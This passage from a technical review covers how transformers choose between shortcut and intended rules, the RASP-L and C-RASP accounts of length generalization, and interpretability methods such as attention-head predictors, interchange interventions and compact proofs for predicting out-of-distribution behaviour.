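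Variety in this experiment made networks more likely to adopt some general rule, but not necessarily the intended one. In the copying task, variety favoured the intended rule because the researchers varied the gap, which only the shortcut depends on. "Diverse data" is therefore too vague as advice for avoiding shortcuts, because the variation has to make the shortcut harder to use.

Based on these results, Qin and colleagues suggest that competition between the two kinds of sentence in the training data caused the late change of rule that Murty and colleagues observed. When only one kind was present, networks learned the corresponding rule without a delay.

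### Is the intended rule the simplest?

Another common argument for expecting the intended rule is that training favours simple solutions and that true rules tend to be simple. There is a sound mathematical basis for part of it. Suppose a learner picks the rule with the shortest description among all those that fit *n* training examples. If that description takes *k* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule's error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most

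(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

With a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.7%. There are few short descriptions, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit so many examples by luck.

The guarantee covers only inputs like those in training, and it applies to shortcuts as well. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which the shortcut has the shorter description. In the first, a string is true if it is some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A program that looks for those two strings fits the training data and can be shorter than one that compares the number of 0s with the number of 1s, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

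In the second example, two points are marked in a network of connected points. In the true cases, they lie exactly opposite each other on the same ring, and in the false cases, they lie on separate rings. The intended rule is to check whether the points are opposite each other, but checking whether any path connects them also gives the right answer in every training case. The path check is usually the simpler program, but it fails when the points are on the same ring and not opposite each other.

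More data of the same kind would help in the first example but not in the second. If the training strings had up to 100 symbols, the list of true ones would have 50 entries, and the counting program would probably be shorter than the list. But the connectivity check fits any number of training cases built in the same way without getting longer. A learner that prefers short programs would abandon it only if the training data included connected points that are not opposite.

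Yang, Li and colleagues also tested a different remedy, hiding the information that the shortcut needs. Their transformers evaluated nested arithmetic expressions by solving one subproblem after another. One version could read everything written so far, and the other saw only the current subproblem. Both were nearly perfect on calculations as long as those in training. On longer ones, the version that could read everything became much less accurate, while the restricted version remained accurate until the subproblems themselves became longer than any in training. The researchers prove that a transformer with the full text can imitate the restricted version with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more weights, so training failed to find the intended rule even though such a transformer can implement it.

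### Short programs for transformers

Which rule is simplest depends on the language used to describe it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) measures simplicity in RASP-L, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Its programs can compare positions and move to the next or previous one, but they can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of a string.

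One of their experiments shows why the choice of language matters. A transformer was trained to detect whether 20 bits were all 1s, and in training, 0s appeared only among the first 15. If simplicity is measured by polynomial degree, the simplest rule that fits the training data ignores the last five bits. But the intended rule is simpler in RASP-L, because one line can search the whole string for a 0, and limiting the search to the first 15 bits would make the program longer. The trained transformer followed the intended rule and was right 100% of the time when the 0 was among the last five bits.

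On this basis, Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture. A transformer that has fully learned a task on short inputs is likely to succeed on longer ones if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can solve it.
- The training data is diverse enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs.

The idea behind the conjecture is that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data, whether or not that program is the intended one. The third condition rules out shortcuts by assumption, so the conjecture doesn't imply that simplicity favours the intended rule.

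The results were consistent with the conjecture. Transformers could handle longer inputs than they were trained on when counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols, all of which have short programs. They couldn't do so for ordinary addition, parity or copying with repeated symbols, for which the researchers had no short program. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training. Networks also learned to count much further than in training if their training sequences varied in length, but not if the sequences were all the same length.

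Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to improve results on parity. They let the network write down the running answer and added markers that helped it find its place in the input, which gave the task a short program. Every network trained on inputs of up to 40 bits then solved inputs of 50 bits. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, they added intermediate steps that needed a longer program than the original task, and accuracy fell, as they expected. These tests are more convincing than a list of successes and failures because the researchers changed the format and correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall.

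The conjecture's main weakness is that nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program that fits a given training set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict how diverse the data must be, or how far beyond the training length a network will succeed.

Later work made the conjecture more precise. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, a language whose programs count how often something has occurred so far and compare the counts. It proves that transformers will generalize to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that this proof assumes an idealized form of learning, in which transformers trained on longer and longer inputs converge on one algorithm. The proof doesn't establish that gradient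 descent works this way.

Even so, C-RASP has predicted experimental results well. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure that decides whether a given task solvable by a finite automaton has a C-RASP program. Two of their tasks look almost identical. One accepts strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, and the other accepts strings built from *ab* and *aabb*. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled longer strings clearly better on one task than on the other, which earlier theories couldn't explain. Across a broad set of such tasks, the existence of a C-RASP program predicted success on longer strings better than any earlier classification.

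It is less clear how much training data this success requires. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula can give a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program of a given size. But it gives an exponential bound for a restricted version of C-RASP that has the same power as transformers with fixed numerical precision.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an apparent counterexample. C-RASP can't express parity for strings of arbitrary length, but it can if the number of 1s never exceeds some limit *k*. Transformers should therefore generalize this limited version to longer strings, yet in experiments they fail even with a limit of 50. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that an ideal learner needs at most a number of examples exponential in *k*. For checking whether a string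 contains more than *k* 1s, a number polynomial in *k* is enough, and transformers do much better on such tasks in their experiments.

The difference comes from the length of the programs. The program for limited parity grows polynomially with *k*, while the one for the simple check grows only with the number of digits in *k*. This supports Zhou and colleagues' original emphasis on short programs, since a program may exist but be too long to learn from a realistic amount of data. But the bounds give a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than necessary, so they don't prove that a lack of data caused the failures on limited parity.

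## Do patterns seen on familiar inputs predict the rule used on unfamiliar ones?

Researchers usually find out which rule a network has learned by testing it on disagreement inputs. Li and colleagues found that, for the bracket networks described earlier, they could often tell without such inputs by looking inside a network while it processed strings like those in training. They also found that an internal pattern can predict a network's behaviour without causing it.

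### Strings that separate the rules

The counting rule requires only equal totals of opening and closing brackets, while the nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below zero. Three short strings show where the rules agree and differ:

| String | Depth after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where strings of this kind appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | training and ID test |
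| "(()" | 1, 2, 1 | false | false | training and ID test |
| "))((" | −1, −2, −1, 0 | true | false | OOD test only |

The study's strings all have an even length, from 2 to 40 symbols, so a false training string could be "((()" but not "(()". The researchers generated 200,000 different training strings, half of them true, and showed each network the full set five times. They trained transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of these 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data, which made 270 networks in total.

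A network's OOD score is the share of the 1,000 OOD strings that it labels false, so a score of zero suggests that the network is counting. A high score could come from the nesting rule or from another rule that fits every training string. One such rule, "equal totals, an opening bracket first and a closing bracket last", would score about 81% on OOD strings of 20 symbols. Only three of the 270 networks labelled all the OOD strings false, and 28 scored at least 90%. When Li and colleagues describe a network as following the nesting rule, they usually mean that it follows the rule approximately.

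### The rules that networks learned

The researchers mapped the networks so that those with similar outputs on the OOD strings lay close together, and three clusters appeared. One contained networks that scored near zero because they used counting, and another contained networks that scored high because they used nesting. The third contained the 18 one-layer networks that classified OOD strings by their first symbol and scored about 55%.

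Li and colleagues see these clusters as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between. But during training, only 53% of the networks reached an OOD score of at most 20% or at least 80% and then stayed there.

The first-symbol networks are puzzling because they used this rule only on OOD strings. The researchers suggest that the cause is a vestigial circuit left over from early training, when the first symbol is a useful clue because every true string starts with an opening bracket. The network later learns to suppress this circuit on ID strings, where it causes errors, but nothing in training makes it do so on OOD strings.

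Two observations support this. The first-symbol rule survived only in networks trained without weight decay, which would have removed a circuit that no longer helped. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting passed through a phase in which they scored about 55% OOD, and copies saved during that phase almost always classified OOD strings by their first symbol. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a language model, where some heuristics from the middle of training gradually became vestigial.

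However, nobody located the leftover circuit, and the networks' answers can be explained without any suppression. The rule "true if the totals are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket" fits every training string. All OOD strings have equal totals, so the rule's output on them depends only on the first symbol, and this one rule accounts for the networks' answers on both ID and OOD strings. The first-symbol check may still be left over from early training, since the network could drop it without losing ID accuracy.

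Depth had a large effect on which rule a network learned, while the number of attention heads made no significant difference. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two-layer networks tended towards it, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied most, with 13 scoring at least 90% and 20 scoring below 10%. Medium depth was also best in the grammar experiments of Murty and colleagues.

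Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in those with two. With the strongest weight decay, every two-layer network scored above 50%. Weight decay may well favour the simplest rule, but if so, which rule is simplest depends on the architecture.

Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the data, could also move the OOD score by more than 90 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time. All of them scored above 60%, so none had learned the counting rule.

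### Heads that track depth

A network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket. Li and colleagues examined how much each head attends from this marker to each bracket. They call a position where the depth is below zero a violation, because one is enough to break the nesting rule.

A head tracks depth on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other position, or if it gives every violation less. A head is hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

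Nearly all the hierarchical heads belonged to one of two types. A violation-detecting head pays more attention to violations, wherever they are. A sign-matching head pays more attention to violations if the string ends at a negative depth, and to the other positions if it doesn't. A head has to behave this way on at least 80% of the relevant strings to count as either type. The two types can agree or disagree, depending on how the string ends:

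| String | Depth after each symbol | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "()))" (ID, false) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | symbols 3 and 4 | symbols 3 and 4 |
| ")(((" (ID, false) | −1, 0, 1, 2 | symbol 1 | symbols 2, 3 and 4 |
| "))((" (OOD) | −1, −2, −1, 0 | symbols 1, 2 and 3 | symbol 4 |

Among the networks with hierarchical heads on in-distribution data, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. No first-layer head was hierarchical, so one-layer networks had none.

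These heads provide the kind of clue described earlier because their activations track where the depth falls below zero, which only the nesting rule requires. A network would not need to track this on ID strings, because every ID string that contains a violation also has unequal totals.

The heads did not always behave the same way on unfamiliar strings. Of the heads that were hierarchical on ID data, 23% were not hierarchical on OOD data, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads became violation-detecting. An accurate description of what one of these heads does on ID strings would therefore often be wrong for OOD strings, even if the prediction about the network's answers was right.

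### How good the predictions are

Of the two- and three-layer networks with at least one hierarchical head on in-distribution data, 96% scored above 50% on the out-of-distribution strings. Of the networks that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head. A hierarchical head is therefore strong evidence that a network leans towards nesting, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, help explain why some networks handle nesting without an attention head that visibly tracks it. They studied transformers that predict the next bracket in strings with several types of bracket. A textbook solution is to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open. They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task even if its second layer attends equally to everything, as long as the contributions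 of matching brackets cancel out. The networks they trained were at least 97% accurate but typically did not show the textbook pattern. Networks in which matching brackets came closer to cancelling out generalized better, so a property of several parts working together was informative about generalization even though a single head's attention was not.

Depth and weight decay also affect which rule a network learns, so a hierarchical head might only reflect those settings. To check this, Li and colleagues compared networks with the same depth and weight decay. In every multilayer setting where some networks scored above 50% and others below, the median score of networks without a hierarchical head was no higher than the lower quartile of those with one. Each setting had only 30 networks, and the researchers report a statistically significant difference in only one setting, three layers with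 weight decay of 0.001.

They then used three predictors to predict the rules of held-out networks. The first was the presence of a hierarchical head. The second used five general statistics about attention, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the positions. The third used only depth, number of heads and weight decay. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5.

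| Predictor | Networks held back at random | All networks with one combination of depth and weight decay held back |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks were available for comparison, the training settings predicted the rule better than anything inside the network. The random split also made the task easier because a third of the networks have one layer, and these neither nest nor have hierarchical heads. A harder test held back every network with a particular depth and weight decay. The settings were then almost useless for prediction, while the hierarchical head still gave a score of 0.73. This is the best evidence that looking inside a network helps predict its rule, although a score of 0.73 means that more than a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong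 order or undecided.

The general statistics did slightly better than the head in both tests, even though they aren't based on the nesting rule. The attention evidently contains information about the rule that is useful even if nobody understands it. The head's advantage is that a researcher who knows the two rules can work out that such a head would be a sign of nesting before testing any network on OOD strings. The general statistics are useful only after someone has fitted a predictor to networks whose rules are known.

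### Flattening the attention

To test whether networks rely on these patterns, the researchers made every head attend equally to all the tokens available to it. This ablation removes any preference for violations but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They changed all heads at once to treat every network alike, however many hierarchical heads it had.

A network can still apply the nesting rule after this change. A head in the first layer can count each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1, and average the values up to each position. The average is negative exactly when the depth is negative. The rest of the layer can turn every negative average into a 1 and every other average into a 0, and the second layer can average these numbers. For "))((", the first averages are −1, −1, −1/3 and 0, which become 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 3/4. A final average above zero means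 the string contains a violation. This procedure needs two layers, which fits the finding that one-layer networks never learned the rule.

In networks whose heads detected violations on the OOD strings, flattening the attention lowered the OOD score, so the pattern had been helping these networks apply the nesting rule. In networks with sign-matching heads, flattening raised the score, so these heads had been suppressing the rule, even though networks with sign-matching heads were more likely to follow the rule. The results were similar when the researchers flattened one head at a time, or gave each head its average attention pattern instead of a uniform one.

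Every OOD string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head directs attention to the positions where nothing is wrong and away from the violations, which may be why these heads interfere. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They don't think the heads are leftovers from early training, because such heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay.

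This result depends on classifying the heads by their behaviour on OOD strings, whereas the predictions used their behaviour on ID strings. When the researchers classified heads by ID behaviour instead, flattening the attention tended to lower the OOD score for both types. One likely reason is that a quarter of the sign-matching heads became violation-detecting on OOD strings. The heads that predicted nesting were therefore more closely involved in it than the result for sign-matching heads alone suggests.

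Flattening the attention lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Across networks, the effects on ID and OOD accuracy were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that can take over on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. The reason may be simpler, since comparing totals is enough to answer every ID string, and a head that attends equally to all brackets can still do that. On either explanation, a researcher who ablated a mechanism and tested only on ID strings could wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

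### Forming questions

The revised version of the study adds a second task, the same question formation task that Murty and colleagues and Qin and colleagues used. The shortcut in this task is to move the first auxiliary verb instead of the main clause's auxiliary. The 79 networks each had six layers and about 19 million weights, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds. All of them formed familiar questions perfectly.

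Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the network starts generating the question. They counted a head if it was in the first three layers and placed more than 20% of its attention on that word in at least 80% of ID sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had at least one such head.

About 45 of the 59 networks with such a head (76%) mostly followed the intended rule on OOD sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. Networks with the head made up 85% of those that mostly followed the rule. Since about two-thirds of all the networks did so, finding the head raises the chance only from 67% to 76%. The absence of a head lowers it to about 40%, so absence is more informative here than it was for brackets. In the held-out test, the head had an AUROC of 0.76 and the general attention statistics had 0.72.

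The reasoning behind this predictor is weaker than for brackets. In every ID sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that looks for the first auxiliary, as the shortcut requires, would also meet the criterion. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in an imaginary translation model. If every man in its training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, a neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either profession or gender, and only other data can show which. Calling the head a "Main Auxiliary-Detecting head" therefore assumes an interpretation that the ID sentences can't confirm. The head does predict the rule to some extent, but nobody could have been confident of that before seeing the OOD results.

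Ablating these heads changed out-of-distribution performance by less than one percentage point on average and left in-distribution accuracy perfect. The heads neither supported nor suppressed the intended rule. Li and colleagues conclude that the result for sign-matching heads shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that it is typical.

### Prediction without a causal explanation

Many interpretability researchers accept an account of a network only if changing the proposed mechanism changes the output as expected. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, an early version of the bracket study, that this shouldn't be the only standard. In the later paper, Li and colleagues say that researchers can show they understand a system by predicting what it will do, as well as by controlling it. They take an instrumentalist view, on which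 a scientific model is good enough if its predictions are right, whether or not its parts correspond to real causes. They add that causal findings also have problems, because several explanations often fit the same intervention and the effect may change when the data does.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case by comparison with medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease long before anyone had worked out the biology. The researchers measured how compressed image classifiers' activations were for each familiar category. Networks with strongly compressed activations tended to do worse when their features were used for new categories. The researchers then compared two versions of publicly available networks, where the newer version was always more accurate on ID images. Their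 measure picked the version that did better on new categories in 73% of comparisons, while ID accuracy picked it in only 37%.

The opposing view is that a correlation whose cause is unknown can break down at any time. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that success on one set of data supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. For example, the sign-matching heads were correlated with nesting in these networks, but nobody knows why, so we can't say in which other networks the correlation would hold.

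Similar measures have failed in some settings, which is a reason for caution. In the study by Chou and colleagues, the link between compression and OOD accuracy did not extend to blurred or otherwise corrupted images of the familiar categories, for which ID accuracy was the best predictor. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, tested 24 measures meant to predict how well a network does on held-out ID data. Some worked well on average, but for every measure there was some change to the training setup whose effect it always predicted wrongly. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, found that a slight change in the learning rate can reverse the trend in some measures while hardly affecting the network's performance. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) finds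 that the usefulness of such measures also depends heavily on the conditions for corrupted images.

Li and colleagues' strictest test covers only a small change of this kind. The held-out networks had an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay, but they were still small transformers trained on the same strings. The predictor doesn't apply to the LSTMs, which have no attention heads. For question formation, the researchers had to define a new kind of head, which they could do only because they knew the grammar of the sentences.

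The method also depends on information that is missing in the cases where it would be most useful. To learn that a hierarchical head predicts nesting, the researchers had to test the networks on strings where the two rules disagree. Anyone who has such strings can run a new network on them, which is quick and more reliable than a score of 0.73. Predictions from ID data would be valuable when nobody can produce the unfamiliar inputs, but then nobody can check the predictor on similar networks either. The predictor would have to come from another task or another kind of network, and these experiments provide no evidence that it would transfer.

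Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested a more varied set of 48 image classifiers, with four architectures and four training methods. They gave each network a score that is high if it uses similar circuits for the same category in different styles of picture and distinct circuits for different categories. The score's rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.88, versus 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations. However, their proof that the ranking will be correct assumes that networks with higher OOD accuracy also have higher scores. They support this assumption with tests on networks whose OOD accuracy they knew, so it remains uncertain for other kinds of network.

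Such a predictor can also select only from rules that somebody has listed. The absence of a hierarchical head correctly suggests that a one-layer network doesn't check nesting, but it can't show whether the network only counts or also checks the first symbol. Li and colleagues acknowledge that informative structures will be harder to recognise in larger models, where researchers may not know the possible rules and a single head usually matters less.

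Early evidence from large language models is not encouraging, although it comes from a different prediction task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript.

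## Does finding the cause of an answer make predictions more reliable?

Some attention heads that predicted the nesting rule in the bracket networks interfered with that rule on unfamiliar strings. A prediction might be more reliable if it were based on a part of the network that helps produce the answer. Researchers look for such parts by changing an internal value and checking whether the answer changes as it would under a proposed algorithm.

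### Swapping a value between two inputs

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on one input but replaces one of its internal values with the value it has on another input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used these interventions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds.

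The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true. For an item that costs $7 and bounds of $5 and $10, both checks succeed. The table shows what the algorithm predicts for this $7 question when a researcher replaces one of its checks with the value from a second question:

| Second question | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Its own answer | $7 question with lower check swapped | $7 question with upper check swapped |
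|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6, between $8 and $12 | false | true | no | no | yes |
| $6, between $2 and $4 | true | false | no | yes | no |
| $4, between $3 and $9 | true | true | yes | yes | yes |

The first two rows are the strictest test of the algorithm because the answer to the second question is no in both. A value that stored the final answer would therefore change the answer to the $7 question to no in both rows, while a value that stores the lower-bound check should do so only in the first.

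The researcher also has to find where the model stores each check, which may be spread over many activations. Huang and colleagues searched for directions in a layer's activations and swapped only the part along those directions. If a layer had two activations and the first stored the check, replacing the first activation in (0.9, 0.2) with the first from (−0.7, 0.5) would give (−0.7, 0.2). The search adjusts the directions so that the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

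In the price task, the lower-bound check appeared in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12. When a price failed the lower-bound check, the model seemed to output "no" without using the upper-bound check. Skipping the second check saves a step and does no harm, because the answer is no either way.

### Predicting single answers

Huang and colleagues used the values they had located to predict whether the model's answer to a new question was correct. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model used the known algorithm to reach that answer.

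Suppose the model answers yes to a new question, whether £9 is between £6 and £11. If it used the algorithm, both checks came out true. The researchers can insert its value for the lower-bound check into questions that the model is known to answer correctly, such as whether $6 is between $8 and $12. Only the lower-bound check fails in that question, so inserting a value of true should change the model's answer from no to yes. If this happened in nine out of ten such questions, the score would be 0.9. A low score would suggest that the model had reached its answer to the new question in some other way. The method doesn't need the correct answer to the new question or any examples of wrong answers, but it has to run the model once for every swap.

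Value probing takes less compute. The researchers train a simple classifier to read the value of a check from the directions they have found. If the classifier is unsure about a new question, they predict that the model's answer is wrong.

They compared these methods with two kinds of baseline that don't use the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. The other is a probe trained to predict whether the answer is correct from the model's activations, such as those at the last word of the prompt.

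The other four tasks were naming the person a sentence mentions only once, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what Llama's training data contained, so "OOD" here means different from the questions the researchers used to locate the mechanism. They changed the wording, language or format in ways that kept the correct algorithm the same but lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

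They measured success by AUC-ROC, another name for AUROC, which here shows how often a method scores a correct answer above a wrong one. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten OOD conditions, and the paper reports an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier baselines. The gain varied widely:

| Task | Change to the questions | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation |
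|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name mentioned once | names in Chinese | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city | prompt format in Japanese | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Country of a city | misleading choice of examples | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions | extra, misleading option | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter | longer passage | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter | reworded question | 0.74 | 0.77 |

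The gain was largest on the two tasks with a fully specified algorithm. The exam questions cover 57 subjects that share little except the multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism explains how the model selects an option but not how it solves a law or algebra question.

On familiar questions, the causal methods had little or no advantage. In the price task, a probe at the last word of the prompt scored 0.96, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. With a different currency sign, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.86. A researcher who chose between them by their scores on familiar questions would have picked the probe, which was less accurate when the currency sign changed.

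Another experiment varied how misleading the prompts were. Each prompt gave two example cities from the same country before asking which country another city was in, which could lead the model to repeat the examples' country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

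Probing a causally important location was not enough by itself to make predictions reliable. A correctness probe trained on the price checks scored 0.96 on familiar questions but only 0.69 on questions with the new currency sign. Value probing scored only 0.61 on the Chinese names, where counterfactual simulation was almost perfect. Much of the benefit therefore came from testing whether the value still had its usual effect.

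### Looking for the steps of a known program

Counterfactual simulation requires someone to propose the right algorithm. For transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, the proposed algorithm can be a program in RASP-L, the language used in the conjecture of Zhou and colleagues. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* (2026) looks for the intermediate results of such a program inside transformers that generalize to out-of-distribution inputs. For example, a program that finds the most frequent symbol might first count each symbol, and a probe could then test whether the activations contain those counts.

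In the RASP-L study, simple linear probes could read the intermediate results of several algorithms from the networks' activations. That alone would be weak evidence that the networks used these results, because a network can carry information it doesn't use. For instance, Qiu and colleagues could still read the spurious feature from networks that had already learned the core one. The RASP-L study therefore also intervened on the parts of the activations that the probes read, and found that high accuracy depended on them.

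This explains generalization that researchers had already observed. To predict it, they would have to examine networks with equal ID accuracy, find the program's steps in some and not in others, and only then test them all on OOD inputs.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program and use interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient for the task. The method often recovered short, readable programs from small transformers that handled inputs longer than those in training. These programs also explain the network after the fact, but somebody could run one on new inputs and compare its answers with the network's.

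### When a simplified description stops matching

A recovered program or a small set of directions leaves out part of the network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplifications still match the network on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks were perfectly accurate on familiar nesting patterns, almost perfectly accurate on new ones, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

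The second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. The researchers simplified these by keeping only the directions in which they varied most on training strings. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but the two often differed on new patterns, where the original was still almost perfect. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have expected the network to generalize worse than it did.

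A different simplification gave the opposite error. When the researchers made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. This simplification didn't depend on any data, so fitting a description to the training inputs can't be the only cause of such mismatches.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the main directions capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These features may be enough for easy strings, while harder strings need finer distinctions that account for little of the variation in the activations.

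They found a similar problem in transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The drop was largest when the network had to repeat a word used earlier. Simplifying one head lowered agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The match was not noticeably worse on Java code with deeper nesting.

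Counterfactual simulation has the same risk, because Huang, Tao and colleagues found their directions using familiar questions. But it leaves the rest of the model in place and tests each new question separately, so it can show that the known mechanism has stopped working, though not what has replaced it.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) offers a partial remedy with algorithms that find circuits and prove that each one agrees with the full network throughout a chosen continuous region of inputs. The guarantee covers only that region, so the researcher still has to decide in advance which inputs matter.

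### Proving accuracy from the weights

A proof of accuracy includes a bound on how far a simplified description could be from the real network, so it doesn't rely on the description being faithful. An input counts as correct only if an error of that size couldn't change the answer.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this to 151 one-layer transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has only 8,320 weights. Its single attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

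There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. One proof reduces them to lists with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. To cover 12, 40, 7, 25, it checks lists made from 40, 25 and 12, and from 40, 25 and 7. Attention forms a weighted average, so a network of this type that is right on all the simpler lists must also be right on the original. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and give weaker guarantees:

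| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |

These guarantees are for average accuracy over all valid lists, including those unlike the training data. But an average can hide a systematic failure. Lists in strictly ascending order make up only 3.8% of the total, so a network could meet a 95.31% guarantee and still get every one of them wrong. To rule this out, a researcher would have to check which lists the proof shows the network gets right.

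*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* provides proofs for 100 networks that combine permutations of five objects. Each proof starts with an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. Because the task is symmetric, the idealized network's right answer leads by the same margin for every pair of permutations, so one run is enough to measure the margin. The proof then counts the pairs for which this margin exceeds the greatest possible difference between the idealized and the real network.

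It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Proofs based on the coset account of Stander and colleagues gave no useful guarantee for any network.

The paper also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Since a network with another mechanism can also pass these interventions, the original results support the coset account less strongly than they appeared to. The paper concludes that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it, while the reverse holds for proofs.

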